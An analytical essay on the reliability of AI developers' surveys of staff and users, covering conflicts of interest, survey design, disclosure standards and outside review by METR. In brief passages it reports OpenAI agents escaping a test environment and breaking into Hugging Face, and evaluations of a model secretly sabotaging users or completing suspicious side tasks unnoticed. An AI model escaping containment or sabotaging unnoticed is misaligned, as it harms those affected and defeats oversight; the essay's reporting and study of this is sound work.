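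Those fractions imply that about 26% of Americans would feel significant disruption, and that more than half of that group were not worried about dependence. Worry is therefore a poor guide to who relies most on AI. But the disruption question doesn't measure harm. Losing spreadsheets would badly disrupt an accountant's work, but that doesn't mean spreadsheets harm accountants. Someone whose thinking had deteriorated might also not notice, or might say that they could manage well without AI.

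In the survey's short list of limitations, Anthropic notes that the results show what Americans believed in late 2025 and that it is treating them as a baseline. It could usefully have added that people's worries are weak evidence of how many people have been harmed, since a reader could easily take the 56% figure as evidence of widespread dependence.

Only 15% of Americans surveyed trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put holding the companies legally liable for harm among their top three choices. A sponsor trying only to make itself look good would probably have left these questions out.

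### Forecasts of unemployment

The comparison of staff and public expectations is even further from a measure of harm, because it is based on forecasts. Sacher and colleagues asked US adults and Anthropic staff what AI would be able to do, how much it would change their own work and what would happen to unemployment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment. These answers don't show whether AI has already put anyone out of work.

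More than half of the staff expected AI to be capable of at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers. Sacher and colleagues nevertheless found that the link between AI doing someone's own work and higher unemployment was very similar in both groups. Working for a developer therefore did not make staff more relaxed about unemployment, at least after accounting for their higher expectations of AI.

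*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives more detail about the method. The public sample came from an online panel that people choose to join, run by the polling firm Morning Consult. The firm collected 16,395 completed surveys over eight separate days, but only 10,980 remained after it removed repeat respondents. The sample did not include adults who don't use the internet, and Sacher and colleagues acknowledge that weighting may not correct for other differences between panel members and the public. They did not weight the staff poll.

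The two groups also had different answer options. The public could choose "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Staff didn't have that option, though they could skip a question. Sacher and colleagues left out the "don't know" answers, so the 39% of US adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a share of those who gave an opinion. As a share of everyone asked, it would be between 31% and 34%. The figure for staff was 91%, so the different options affect the size of the gap but can't explain most of it.

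Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions again in September. The largest change was in the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery, which rose from 39% to 44%. Repeating a survey is a good test of whether its answers are stable, but it can't reveal an error that both rounds share.

### Did ChatGPT make people lonelier or more dependent?

Phang and colleagues studied people who talked to ChatGPT through its Advanced Voice Mode. They compared a random sample of these users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the feature on at least one day. In November 2024, they surveyed both groups through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website with 11 multiple-choice questions. Replies came from 2,333 people in the random sample and 1,743 power users.

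Ten of the questions asked how far people agreed with a statement, a format prone to acquiescence bias. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be distressed when its voice or personality changed. In both groups, only a minority saw it as a friend or preferred it to talking face to face.

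Phang and colleagues warn that people chose whether to answer, which could have biased the results. The survey also appeared only as a pop-up on the website, although the voice feature had at first been available only on phones. Someone who talked to ChatGPT for hours on a phone and never opened the website would not have seen it.

The logs helped because they did not depend on anyone answering questions. A language model checked more than 3 million conversations without a person reading them. It first looked for broad themes, including loneliness, problematic use and dependence. If it found one, it looked for specific signs, such as the user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. These signs were generally more common among power users, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

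The survey alone would therefore have made heavy users look more like everyone else than their conversations did. An average across all users would also have hidden them. However, the automated checks make mistakes, and signs of emotion don't necessarily indicate harm. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for support after a bereavement may benefit from it.

In the randomized trial, Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They used standard questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

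People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it, and seeing less of other people, even after adjusting for where they started on these measures. But the researchers did not assign how long people talked to it. Someone having a bad month might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Researchers can't tell from the trial whether this happened or ChatGPT caused the loneliness.

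The version of the chatbot *was* randomly assigned, and people using either voice version ended up less lonely and less dependent than people using text, after adjusting for daily use. But people with the voice versions used the chatbot for longer, an average of 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Because the assigned version changed how long people used the chatbot, adjusting for that time can bring back the kind of bias that random assignment is meant to remove.

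Every group used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial also provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

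OpenAI staff led the first paper and co-wrote the second, which MIT researchers led. Both papers reported that heavier use went with more dependence, a finding that an AI developer would be unlikely to invent. The studies make a reasonable case for looking closely at heavy users, but they do not estimate how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI used its logs to estimate how many people showed signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column of the table shows the expected number of such people in a random sample the size of the pop-up survey.

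| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 4,076 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 3 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 6 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 6 |

A survey of a few thousand people could not measure anything this rare, even if everyone answered honestly. People in a mental health crisis may also be less likely to fill in a pop-up questionnaire. Logs are much better suited to measuring such rare events, and the estimates came from the company with the most to lose from high numbers.

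These estimates cover distress from any cause, so they don't show how much of it ChatGPT caused. Many people would have been suicidal before they opened the app, and some may have found help there. Logs also miss people who did not tell the chatbot how they felt and those who had already stopped using it.

Rare conditions are also hard to count accurately because even a low rate of false alarms can inflate the total substantially. Suppose that 0.10% of users were in a certain kind of distress and the automated check found all of them, but also wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else. The check would flag about 0.15% of users, a third of them wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in method could change its figures considerably. Outsiders would need some access to the data to judge how large the error was.

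### What independent surveys found

Rainie and Anderson's survey covered 1,505 American adults in May 2026, including 1,163 who used chatbots. Unlike the Public Record, it asked users about their own experience. Of the users, 39% said they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22% said they had felt manipulated. About half felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking easy shortcuts.

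That 39% is far above the 8% of Anthropic's interviewees who had seen a loss of thinking skills firsthand. The whole difference can't be attributed to who paid, because the surveys also differed in method and sample. Rainie and Anderson asked American users of any chatbot about dependence directly. Anthropic interviewed Claude users around the world and counted what they brought up themselves.

In the Elon survey, the share of users who reported harm to their thinking depended heavily on the question. When asked how AI had affected their critical thinking, 42% said it had improved and 8% said it had worsened, but 39% reported harm in response to another question. A critic of AI could quote the 39% and a developer the 8%. Both figures are self-reports, and people may find it easier to admit to a bad habit than to a decline in their ability.

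Respondents reported which chatbots they used, but the sample was too small to show much about most of them. Only 9% of adults had used Claude in the past week, which would be about 135 people in a sample of 1,505. Estimates about that group would have a margin of error of at least 8 points. A developer studying its own product has a big advantage because it can draw a large random sample of its users.

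The developers' studies largely miss teenagers. The Public Record surveyed people aged 16 and over, the expectations survey covered adults, and the average participant in the ChatGPT trial was 40. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). The survey asked about AI companions, meaning chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend. 72% of the teenagers had used one at least once, and about a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done.

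This is closer to a question about harm, since it concerns something that happened to the respondent. It implies that about a quarter of all the teenagers surveyed had such an experience. But "uncomfortable" could mean anything from an awkward joke to a sexual message, and the figure combines many products. Common Sense Media also has an interest in the result, because it advises against anyone under 18 using AI companions.

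### The Instagram survey that Meta did not publish

A better survey of harm would name a product, describe a specific bad experience and ask whether it had happened within a fixed period. Meta ran a survey like this in 2021, which asked roughly 238,000 Instagram users about bad experiences on the platform in the previous seven days. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances.

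Meta did not publish the results. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had returned as a consultant on Instagram users' wellbeing, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and other executives about the problem in October 2021. Two years later, he took the findings to *The Wall Street Journal* and testified about them to a US Senate subcommittee.

Meta had been publishing a different measure it calls prevalence, the share of Instagram views that went to content breaking its rules. Its spokesman Andy Stone replied to Béjar that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, and that the company acted on both. Meta also said that surveys like this one had led it to introduce features such as warnings on potentially hurtful comments, and that it had created more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families.

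Stone was right that the two measures differ. Suppose that one in every 10,000 posts and messages is abusive, and that a teenager sees 1,400 a week. The chance of seeing at least one abusive item in a week is 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰, or 13%. A company could then truthfully report that 0.01% of what people saw was abusive, even though 13% of teenagers saw abuse in a given week. An unwanted advance may also break no rule, and it would then count in the survey but not in the prevalence figure.

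The reply does not explain why Meta published only the measure that produced small numbers. The survey relied on what teenagers remembered and considered unwanted, and it missed anyone who had left Instagram because of such messages, so the true figure could have been higher or lower than 13%. These limits are weak reasons for giving parents and regulators only the prevalence figures, because Meta could have published the survey result with caveats.

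Outsiders can't know whether AI developers have unpublished surveys of this kind, but Anthropic announced plans for one in March 2026. It said it would interview a small group of Claude users about the chatbot's effects on their wellbeing over time, including whether it was making their lives better in the ways they wanted. That comes much closer to asking about harm from a named product than anything in the 81,000 interviews. Because Anthropic announced the study in advance, outsiders can ask for the results even if they are bad.

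## What does an AI developer stand to gain from a survey's answer?

A payday lender facing a rate cap gains if borrowers say the cap hurt them, and a reader can allow for that. An AI developer's interest is equally clear in only some of its surveys. In others, the same answer would help the company in one way and hurt it in another, so a reader who suspects bias can't tell which way to correct for it. For those surveys, the design and how much of it outsiders can see matter more than who paid.

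| Survey | Outcome measured | Likely users | Answer that helps the sponsor | How directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' Oregon survey | Borrowers' finances after a rate cap | State legislators | The cap hurt borrowers | Directly |
| OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT voice users | Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Regulators, parents, researchers | Little dependence | Directly |
| Anthropic's survey of sixteen staff | Whether a model could replace a junior researcher | Anthropic, outside reviewers | "No", which avoids a safety threshold | Fairly directly, but a "yes" would have required little new |
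| Anthropic's staff productivity surveys | How much more staff get done with AI | Customers, investors, forecasters | High, to sell the model; low, to stay clear of a threshold | Indirectly, both ways |
| Anthropic's interviews of Claude users | Hopes and concerns about AI | Product teams, the press | Positive | Indirectly, because the questions covered all AI |
| Anthropic's Public Record | Public worries and preferred policies | Policymakers | Unclear: worry supports the government action Anthropic wants but may put off customers | Indirectly |
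| Anthropic's survey of expectations | What AI will be able to do by 2030 | Policymakers, investors | Unclear: high expectations attract investment but also raise fears about jobs | Indirectly |

What a sponsor stands to gain from a survey's answer depends more on the question than on the industry. OpenAI had nothing to gain from evidence that ChatGPT makes people dependent, so its position resembled a payday lender's. The payday trade body's two polls on whether borrowers had alternatives showed that even lenders can use opposite answers to some questions.

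How much a developer stands to gain also depends on what it has promised to do. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that if a model reaches the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, the company has pledged to pause development until it can build better controls. If OpenAI asked its staff whether a model had reached that level, it would have about as clear an interest in a "no" as a payday lender has in a favorable survey answer.

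### One questionnaire, two interests

Anthropic asked the sixteen staff both how much Claude Opus 4.6 raised their productivity and whether it could replace a junior researcher. A sponsor that cared only about sales would want a high answer to the first question and a "no" to the second, because it could then advertise a powerful tool without having to add safeguards. Anthropic's results fitted that pattern. The match isn't evidence of slanting, since a tool can double someone's output long before it can do their job. But a sponsor's opposing interests don't cancel out when they apply to separate questions, because each answer can be slanted to suit the sponsor.

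The two interests do conflict under Anthropic's newer threshold, which a model crosses if it doubles the pace of AI progress. High productivity is then both a selling point and evidence that the threshold is near. Anthropic reported a high productivity figure for Claude Mythos Preview but estimated that the threshold was still far off. Redwood Research disputed that estimate. It understood that the speedup needed to reach the threshold is also much lower, at about 8x, in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it privately.

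A developer could therefore publish the high figure and choose a conversion that makes it look harmless, without having to influence its staff's answers. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this deliberately, but the conversion deserves at least as much scrutiny as the survey.

Anthropic has also used a productivity figure as a warning. In June 2026 it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. The same figure could easily be used to sell Claude. Readers could easily take it to mean that people are five times as productive because they write only 20 of every 100 lines, but this ignores the time they spend telling the model what to do and checking the result. Redwood considers the share of code written by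 AI hard to convert into an overall speedup.

### Are warnings of danger good for business?

A company that warns that its models may soon build their own successors is also telling investors that its models are extremely capable. A company's warnings can also lead to rules that suit it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supports the letter but notes that some people dismiss any such effort as motivated by profit.

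Some signers had related worries. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces their comments from the letter's website. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he opposes regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Luke Drago of the AI developer Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands.

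Anthropic's position on distillation, or training a model on a competitor's outputs, shows how hard it can be to separate safety motives from commercial ones. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Amodei also warned about authoritarian governments and about people using models for cyberattacks and biological attacks. A crackdown might reduce those risks, and it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors. Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run.

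The developers say they are sincere. Anthropic said it supported the July letter because its own research pointed to a need for such tools, and OpenAI said AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to slow it down. There is also some evidence that being open about danger hurts a developer's business. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Axios, this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. By late July, Nolan reports, Anthropic had suspended two later models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and the government had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its own.

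Those are large setbacks for a publicity campaign, although Anthropic may not have foreseen them in April. Signing the letter involved much less sacrifice, because the signatories weren't asking any company to slow down at the time. Even a sincere warning can be both wrong and good for business. An employee who honestly fears AI, for example, may overestimate what a model can do. Readers should therefore neither dismiss an alarming survey answer from staff as advertising nor treat it as a reluctant admission, as they might if a lender's own poll found harm.

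### What the respondents stand to gain

Many employees of AI developers own shares in the company, and those shares can make up most of their wealth. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. A 10% fall in the company's value would reduce such a family's wealth by 8.5%.

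Still, one answer among 130 won't change a company's value, so few people would exaggerate in a survey just to get richer. Selection is a more likely problem. People who believe in a company's models are more likely to join it, stay and hold on to their shares, and they may sincerely overrate those models. Loyalty to colleagues could have a similar effect. Self-interest can also lead staff to underrate the models, since few people like reporting that a machine could do their job.

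Other employees took the job because they consider AI dangerous. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote in a comment on the July letter that he had dedicated his career to making advanced AI safe. Whether such people balance out the enthusiasts in a survey depends on the question. Alex Cloud of Anthropic offered his own experience as a reason to worry that the world is not ready, though it reads like a customer testimonial. He commented that a year earlier he had written his own code, whereas now he gives Claude high-level instructions and it runs experiments faster than he ever could.

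Enthusiasm and fear can both raise staff's answers about productivity. On whether a model has crossed a safety threshold, they can have opposite effects, because an enthusiast may want to release the model and a worried colleague may want more safeguards. A mix of motives among the staff therefore gives some protection against bias on the safety question but very little on productivity.

### Candor after the OpenAI dismissals

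Staff may also fear the consequences of an honest answer. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). They said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine. If he was right, the company's interest in a survey would depend partly on which department controlled it.

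The subject came up again in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the hack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

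The three say they were given different reasons for their dismissals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Korbak, verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

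OpenAI says an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI denied that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But OpenAI has not published details of the violations, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

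The dismissals could make staff less candid under either account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that if conduct that was normal a month earlier is now grounds for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". That could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons, because colleagues who don't know the details can't tell which conversations are safe. The three, who are also defending their own conduct, say that their former colleagues are already afraid to speak. Their letter is weak evidence of how many people feel that way.

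Any such fear would probably distort a company's own surveys less than independent ones. At least two of the researchers say they were fired for sharing information with outsiders, which employees do when they talk to an outside evaluator but not when they fill in their employer's questionnaire. Suppose 60 of 120 staff privately think that a model has crossed a threshold, but 20 of those 60 are afraid to tell an outsider. The result of an independent survey should be 50%, but it will be 40% if the 20 decline to take part and 33% if they take part and say "no". Redwood Research would like third parties to survey AI companies' staff, and those surveys would need a credible promise that nobody will be punished for answering.

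### What the July letter shows about staff opinion

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" is a rare source of staff opinion that didn't come from an employer's survey. When akrolsmir copied the list of signers on July 28, the day the letter came out, it had 1,134 names. By early August it had 1,324, according to Willison.

Mowshowitz quotes rough estimates, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed by that first evening. These percentages don't measure support, because a letter doesn't record disagreement. People who didn't sign may have opposed it, missed it or preferred to stay out of public arguments. The share of Anthropic's staff who agreed with the letter could be anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all.

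The letter was not independent of the employers either. Amodei and several other Anthropic founders signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed it. Anthropic's higher rate could mean that its staff were more worried, or that they felt more comfortable signing something their chief executive had signed. Some signers still spoke frankly. Swante Scholz of Google, for example, wrote under his own name that he worried his company was contributing to a race that makes a catastrophe much more likely.

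Of the letter's first 1,134 signers, 267 (24%) were listed as anonymous. They may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers rather than from their managers. Even so, that share is high for a letter with such senior support, and it suggests that Anthropic was unwise to begin a staff questionnaire by asking for the respondent's name.

The wording also attracted people with very different opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and said companies and countries must coordinate to slow down. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he thought AI development was not yet dangerously fast. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the letter for "softpedaling" the risk of human extinction, while Mowshowitz thought its ambiguity was deliberate and justified by the additional signatures. The ambiguity was probably a good way to build a coalition, but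 it weakens the letter as a measure of opinion, just as it would weaken a survey question that people can agree with for opposite reasons.

The letter does show that hundreds of staff at competing companies take the risk of automated AI research seriously enough to say so in public. This is consistent with staff telling Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, because those staff were judging one model over three months and the letter is about what may come later.

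### Correcting for a bias of unknown direction

Extending the earlier example of fair and slanted surveys shows what a reader loses when a sponsor's interest is unclear. The reader again starts 50% confident in a claim, but the questions may now be slanted equally far against it. A survey slanted this way supports the claim 40% of the time if it is true and 10% of the time if it is false.

| Survey | Confidence if the result supports the claim | Confidence if it does not |
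|---|---|---|
| Fair | 80% | 20% |
| Slanted towards the claim | 60% | 20% |
| Slanted against the claim | 80% | 40% |
| Slanted, equally likely either way | 65% | 35% |

The second row resembles a lender's survey. A reader should discount a result that suits the lender, but can accept one that hurts the lender as reported. In the last row, the reader has no reason to adjust either result up or down, and can only be less sure of it.

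Publishing the questionnaire and the original answers would help readers choose which row to use. They can use the second row if they see that the questions lean towards the claim, and the third if the questions lean against it. For a lender's survey, readers can already get a good idea of the right row from the sponsor's interest, but for a developer's survey they more often need the documents.

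One objection is that this is too suspicious, because a company with little to gain from an answer has little reason to distort it. The payday foundation's chairman rewrote whole drafts of an academic paper, and few sponsors would go to that trouble for a result that could hurt them as much as help them. If only one developer survey in five were slanted, and equally often in either direction, a supportive result would justify 77% confidence in the claim, almost as much as a fair survey's result would. Anthropic published unflattering results in the Public Record, which fits this more generous view.

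The objection is persuasive for surveys like that one, where it is hard to say what Anthropic would want the public to answer. It is much less persuasive for questions about safety thresholds and emotional dependence, where one answer is clearly more convenient for the company. A developer with little to gain can also make honest mistakes. Anthropic gained little from making "under 50%" the lowest probability option on its staff survey, since a more precise form might have supported its conclusion better.

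## How could an outsider verify a developer's survey?

Outsiders could check how a developer ran a survey if it published a few documents, most of which would take almost no effort to publish. They would need records or experiments to check whether the answers are true, and the developer usually controls both. Pollsters and courts already have rules for surveys by interested parties, and many of those rules would also suit AI developers.

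### Standards that pollsters and courts use

AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards*, revised in June 2026, require researchers who publish a survey to disclose the sponsor and the original source of the money, the exact questions and any earlier text that might affect the answers, how they found respondents, how they weighted the data, and whose answers they excluded. Within 30 days of a request, they must also provide enough information to work out the response rate. The revised rules also require researchers to publish any instructions they gave a chatbot interviewer and say how people checked its work. Both would be useful to know for the 81,000 interviews that Claude conducted and sorted.

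The rules apply only to published results, so a sponsor can still withhold an unfavorable survey. They also don't require separate disclosure of who wrote the questions, which Zinman's paper on Oregon left unclear.

US courts can be stricter, because the opposing side has an incentive to look for faults. *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) advises judges to ask whether a survey covered the right population, whether the sample represented it, and whether the questions were clear and neutral. Where possible, neither interviewers nor respondents should know who is paying for the survey or why. Lawyers may help with the questions, which the court can read for itself, but they should not take part in the interviewing, counting or interpretation. The side that presents a survey should generally hand over the raw data on request, including any answers it left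 out.

In 2002, a federal judge in New York excluded a survey that failed these tests. Rashaad Marria, a prisoner, had challenged a ban on his group's newspaper, and an expert for the state's prison department emailed questions to prison administrators around the country. The email said the expert was helping to defend the department and that the administrators' answers would be "helpful to us in preparing a defense". Judge Buchwald (2002) ruled in *Marria v. Broaddus* that the biased introduction made the results unreliable.

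The opening of Anthropic's form for its sixteen staff was much milder, and a developer can't hide its identity from its own employees anyway. When respondents have to know the sponsor, Diamond and colleagues suggest asking whether the sponsor's preferred answer is obvious. It would be obvious in a National Rifle Association survey on gun control, but perhaps not in a Department of Justice survey on the same subject.

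### Publishing the questionnaire and the first answers

The easiest check is for the developer to publish its questionnaire and the original answers, from before any follow-up. Readers can then spot slanted wording, missing options and answers that changed later. Because Anthropic had shared its questions privately, METR noticed that the form had a leading heading and included the word "modest", which the risk report left out. If Anthropic had published the form, anyone could have noticed both.

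Anthropic published the first answers for Opus 4.6, but not what it said to the five people it contacted afterwards. Diamond and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking people for an answer can suggest to them that they haven't yet given the "right" one. They recommend keeping a record of the first answer, the interviewer's words and the reply, which for Anthropic would have meant a record of five exchanges.

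Publishing a survey's questions and answers does not show whether the respondents were right or whom the developer chose not to ask. A company could survey only its sixteen most cautious employees, then publish the neutral questionnaire it used and every answer.

### Fixing the decision rule in advance

A developer can also announce beforehand how many "yes" answers would count as crossing a threshold. Anthropic did not do this for Opus 4.6. The table shows how two possible rules would have worked if Anthropic had picked the sixteen people at random.

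| Share of all staff who would say "yes" | Chance that at least 3 of 16 do | Chance that at least 8 of 16 do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 98% | 28% |

The lower threshold would rarely miss widespread concern among the staff, but it would cause more false alarms. Five people said "yes" at first, which is enough to cross the lower threshold but not the higher one. A developer can therefore get the result it wants by choosing the threshold after seeing the answers.

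The rule should also specify whose answers to query or exclude. In its survey of technical workers, METR gave each person points for contradictory or impossible answers and removed the 10 of 359 who had more than five points. It published the scoring system and reported that other cut-offs would leave most of its main results unchanged, although the median for speed could change. This was good disclosure, but registering the cut-off in advance would also have shown that METR had not picked it for its effect on the results.

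Announcing a survey before running it makes bad results harder to hide. Parties to a lawsuit don't have to present a survey that went against them, and Diamond and colleagues explain that this makes them reluctant to reveal their plans early. But in *McNeilab v. American Home Products*, the judge encouraged both sides to submit their survey plans, and the plaintiff changed its survey on his advice. An outside reviewer could advise a developer in the same way. A brief review of Anthropic's draft form might have led it to replace "under 50%" with something more precise.

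A developer could still announce a lax rule, but readers could at least criticize it before they knew which answer it produced.

### Anonymous collection by a third party

An outside firm could collect the answers, keep the names to itself and give the developer only the totals. Staff would have less reason to fear answering honestly, and the developer could not count a missing answer as a "no". The firm could also follow up with a random selection of respondents instead of only those who gave inconvenient answers.

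The developer could still write slanted questions or supply a biased list of names. Harris Interactive collected the answers in the payday trade body's 2013 poll, but it interviewed only borrowers who had already repaid. Anonymity also can't correct a mistake that staff sincerely share.

In a small group, removing names may not be enough to keep respondents anonymous. If only one of sixteen respondents works on chip code, a job title identifies that person. Diamond and colleagues recommend extra care with workplace surveys, such as leaving out details that the other side's expert doesn't need and withholding the data from the client, who may be the respondents' employer.

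Anonymity can also make answers less accurate. Diamond and colleagues point out that people who stand to gain from a survey may exaggerate more if nobody can trace their answers. One option is to warn them that someone may check, although the best practice is unclear. Employees with shares in a developer have a much weaker incentive to exaggerate than people suing for unpaid wages, so in a staff survey, protecting respondents probably matters more than deterring exaggeration.

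### METR's access to Anthropic's private evidence

METR's review of the February risk report is an example of a stronger check, in which an outsider examines material the public can't see. METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and on March 6, 2026, Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the risk report and some results from its monitoring for any speedup in AI research. The team could discuss this material with Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. The team sent a draft list of objections on March 25, a draft review on April 14 and two final versions on April 27.

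This access uncovered the missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no", which outsiders could not have found in the published reports. But METR received only summaries of the follow-ups, so it could not rule out that Anthropic had pressed the five employees. Reading the messages or speaking to the five would have tested this better.

Anthropic read METR's review before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. METR had the right to tell readers about any redactions, and Anthropic made none. Anthropic could also veto the whole review. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions, and it is right to, because a reviewer that needs permission to publish has a reason to soften its criticism. There is little sign that METR softened its own, since it called the evidence in the risk report inadequate. METR was also free to say throughout that it was working on a review,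 so if none had appeared, outsiders could have asked why.

METR did not assess whether Anthropic was justified in keeping the private evidence out of the risk report. It came closer to doing so in its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the risk of Opus 4.6 secretly working against its users. Anthropic let METR read five passages removed from the public version of that report. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, the reasons Anthropic gave, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the passages affected any of METR's objections.

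METR concluded that publishing the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and told the public little about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them. Outsiders who can't read a redacted passage can still learn whether an independent reviewer thought it mattered.

Through its private access, METR also learned from Anthropic that a test of how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had flaws in its method, and that the model's true performance was probably lower than the published score. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

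A review like this shows how a company reached its result, but not whether the sixteen people were right. The reviewer also depends on the company for future access. This review came too late to affect the model's release.

### The same survey at several companies

If two developers asked their staff the same question about productivity, and staff at one reported a fourfold gain while staff at the other reported a twofold gain, outsiders would have a reason to investigate. Using the same wording would also prevent each sponsor from choosing the version that suited it. METR would like to see surveys like its own run inside the major AI companies.

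This check would miss errors that all the companies share. Suppose that AI makes staff 1.5 times as productive at one company and twice as productive at another, and that both groups overestimate their productivity by half. They would report 2.25x and 3x. The comparison would correctly put the second company a third ahead, but both figures would be too high. Differences in candor could also distort the comparison, for example if OpenAI staff were more cautious than others after the October dismissals.

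The rival developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already accepted a common review on a related subject. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models for the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A shared staff questionnaire would be a small further request of companies that have let the same outsider examine their unreleased models.

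### Checking answers against records and trials

The strongest check is to compare answers with what happened. METR's timed trial showed that developers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed, and Indiana's loan database showed that payday borrowers had forecast their borrowing fairly well. An outsider could not have learned either fact by reading the questionnaires closely.

A record check works only if the question is specific. Logs can't show whether a model "could replace" a junior researcher. But staff could pick ten week-long tasks that a junior researcher would normally finish, estimate the model's chance of completing each one, then let it try. If they put the chance at 30% for each task and the model finished three, their estimates would look sound. If it finished eight or more, they would almost certainly have underestimated it, because that would happen only about 0.2% of the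 time if their estimates were right. The forecast for Opus 4.6 covered three months, so Anthropic could run a test like this once that period was over.

Records have limits too. They can't show what would have happened without the product. A trial can show this, but it may take so long that the model is out of date when the results appear. If the developer checks its own records, the check has the same conflict of interest as the survey.

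### Outside research on Claude conversations

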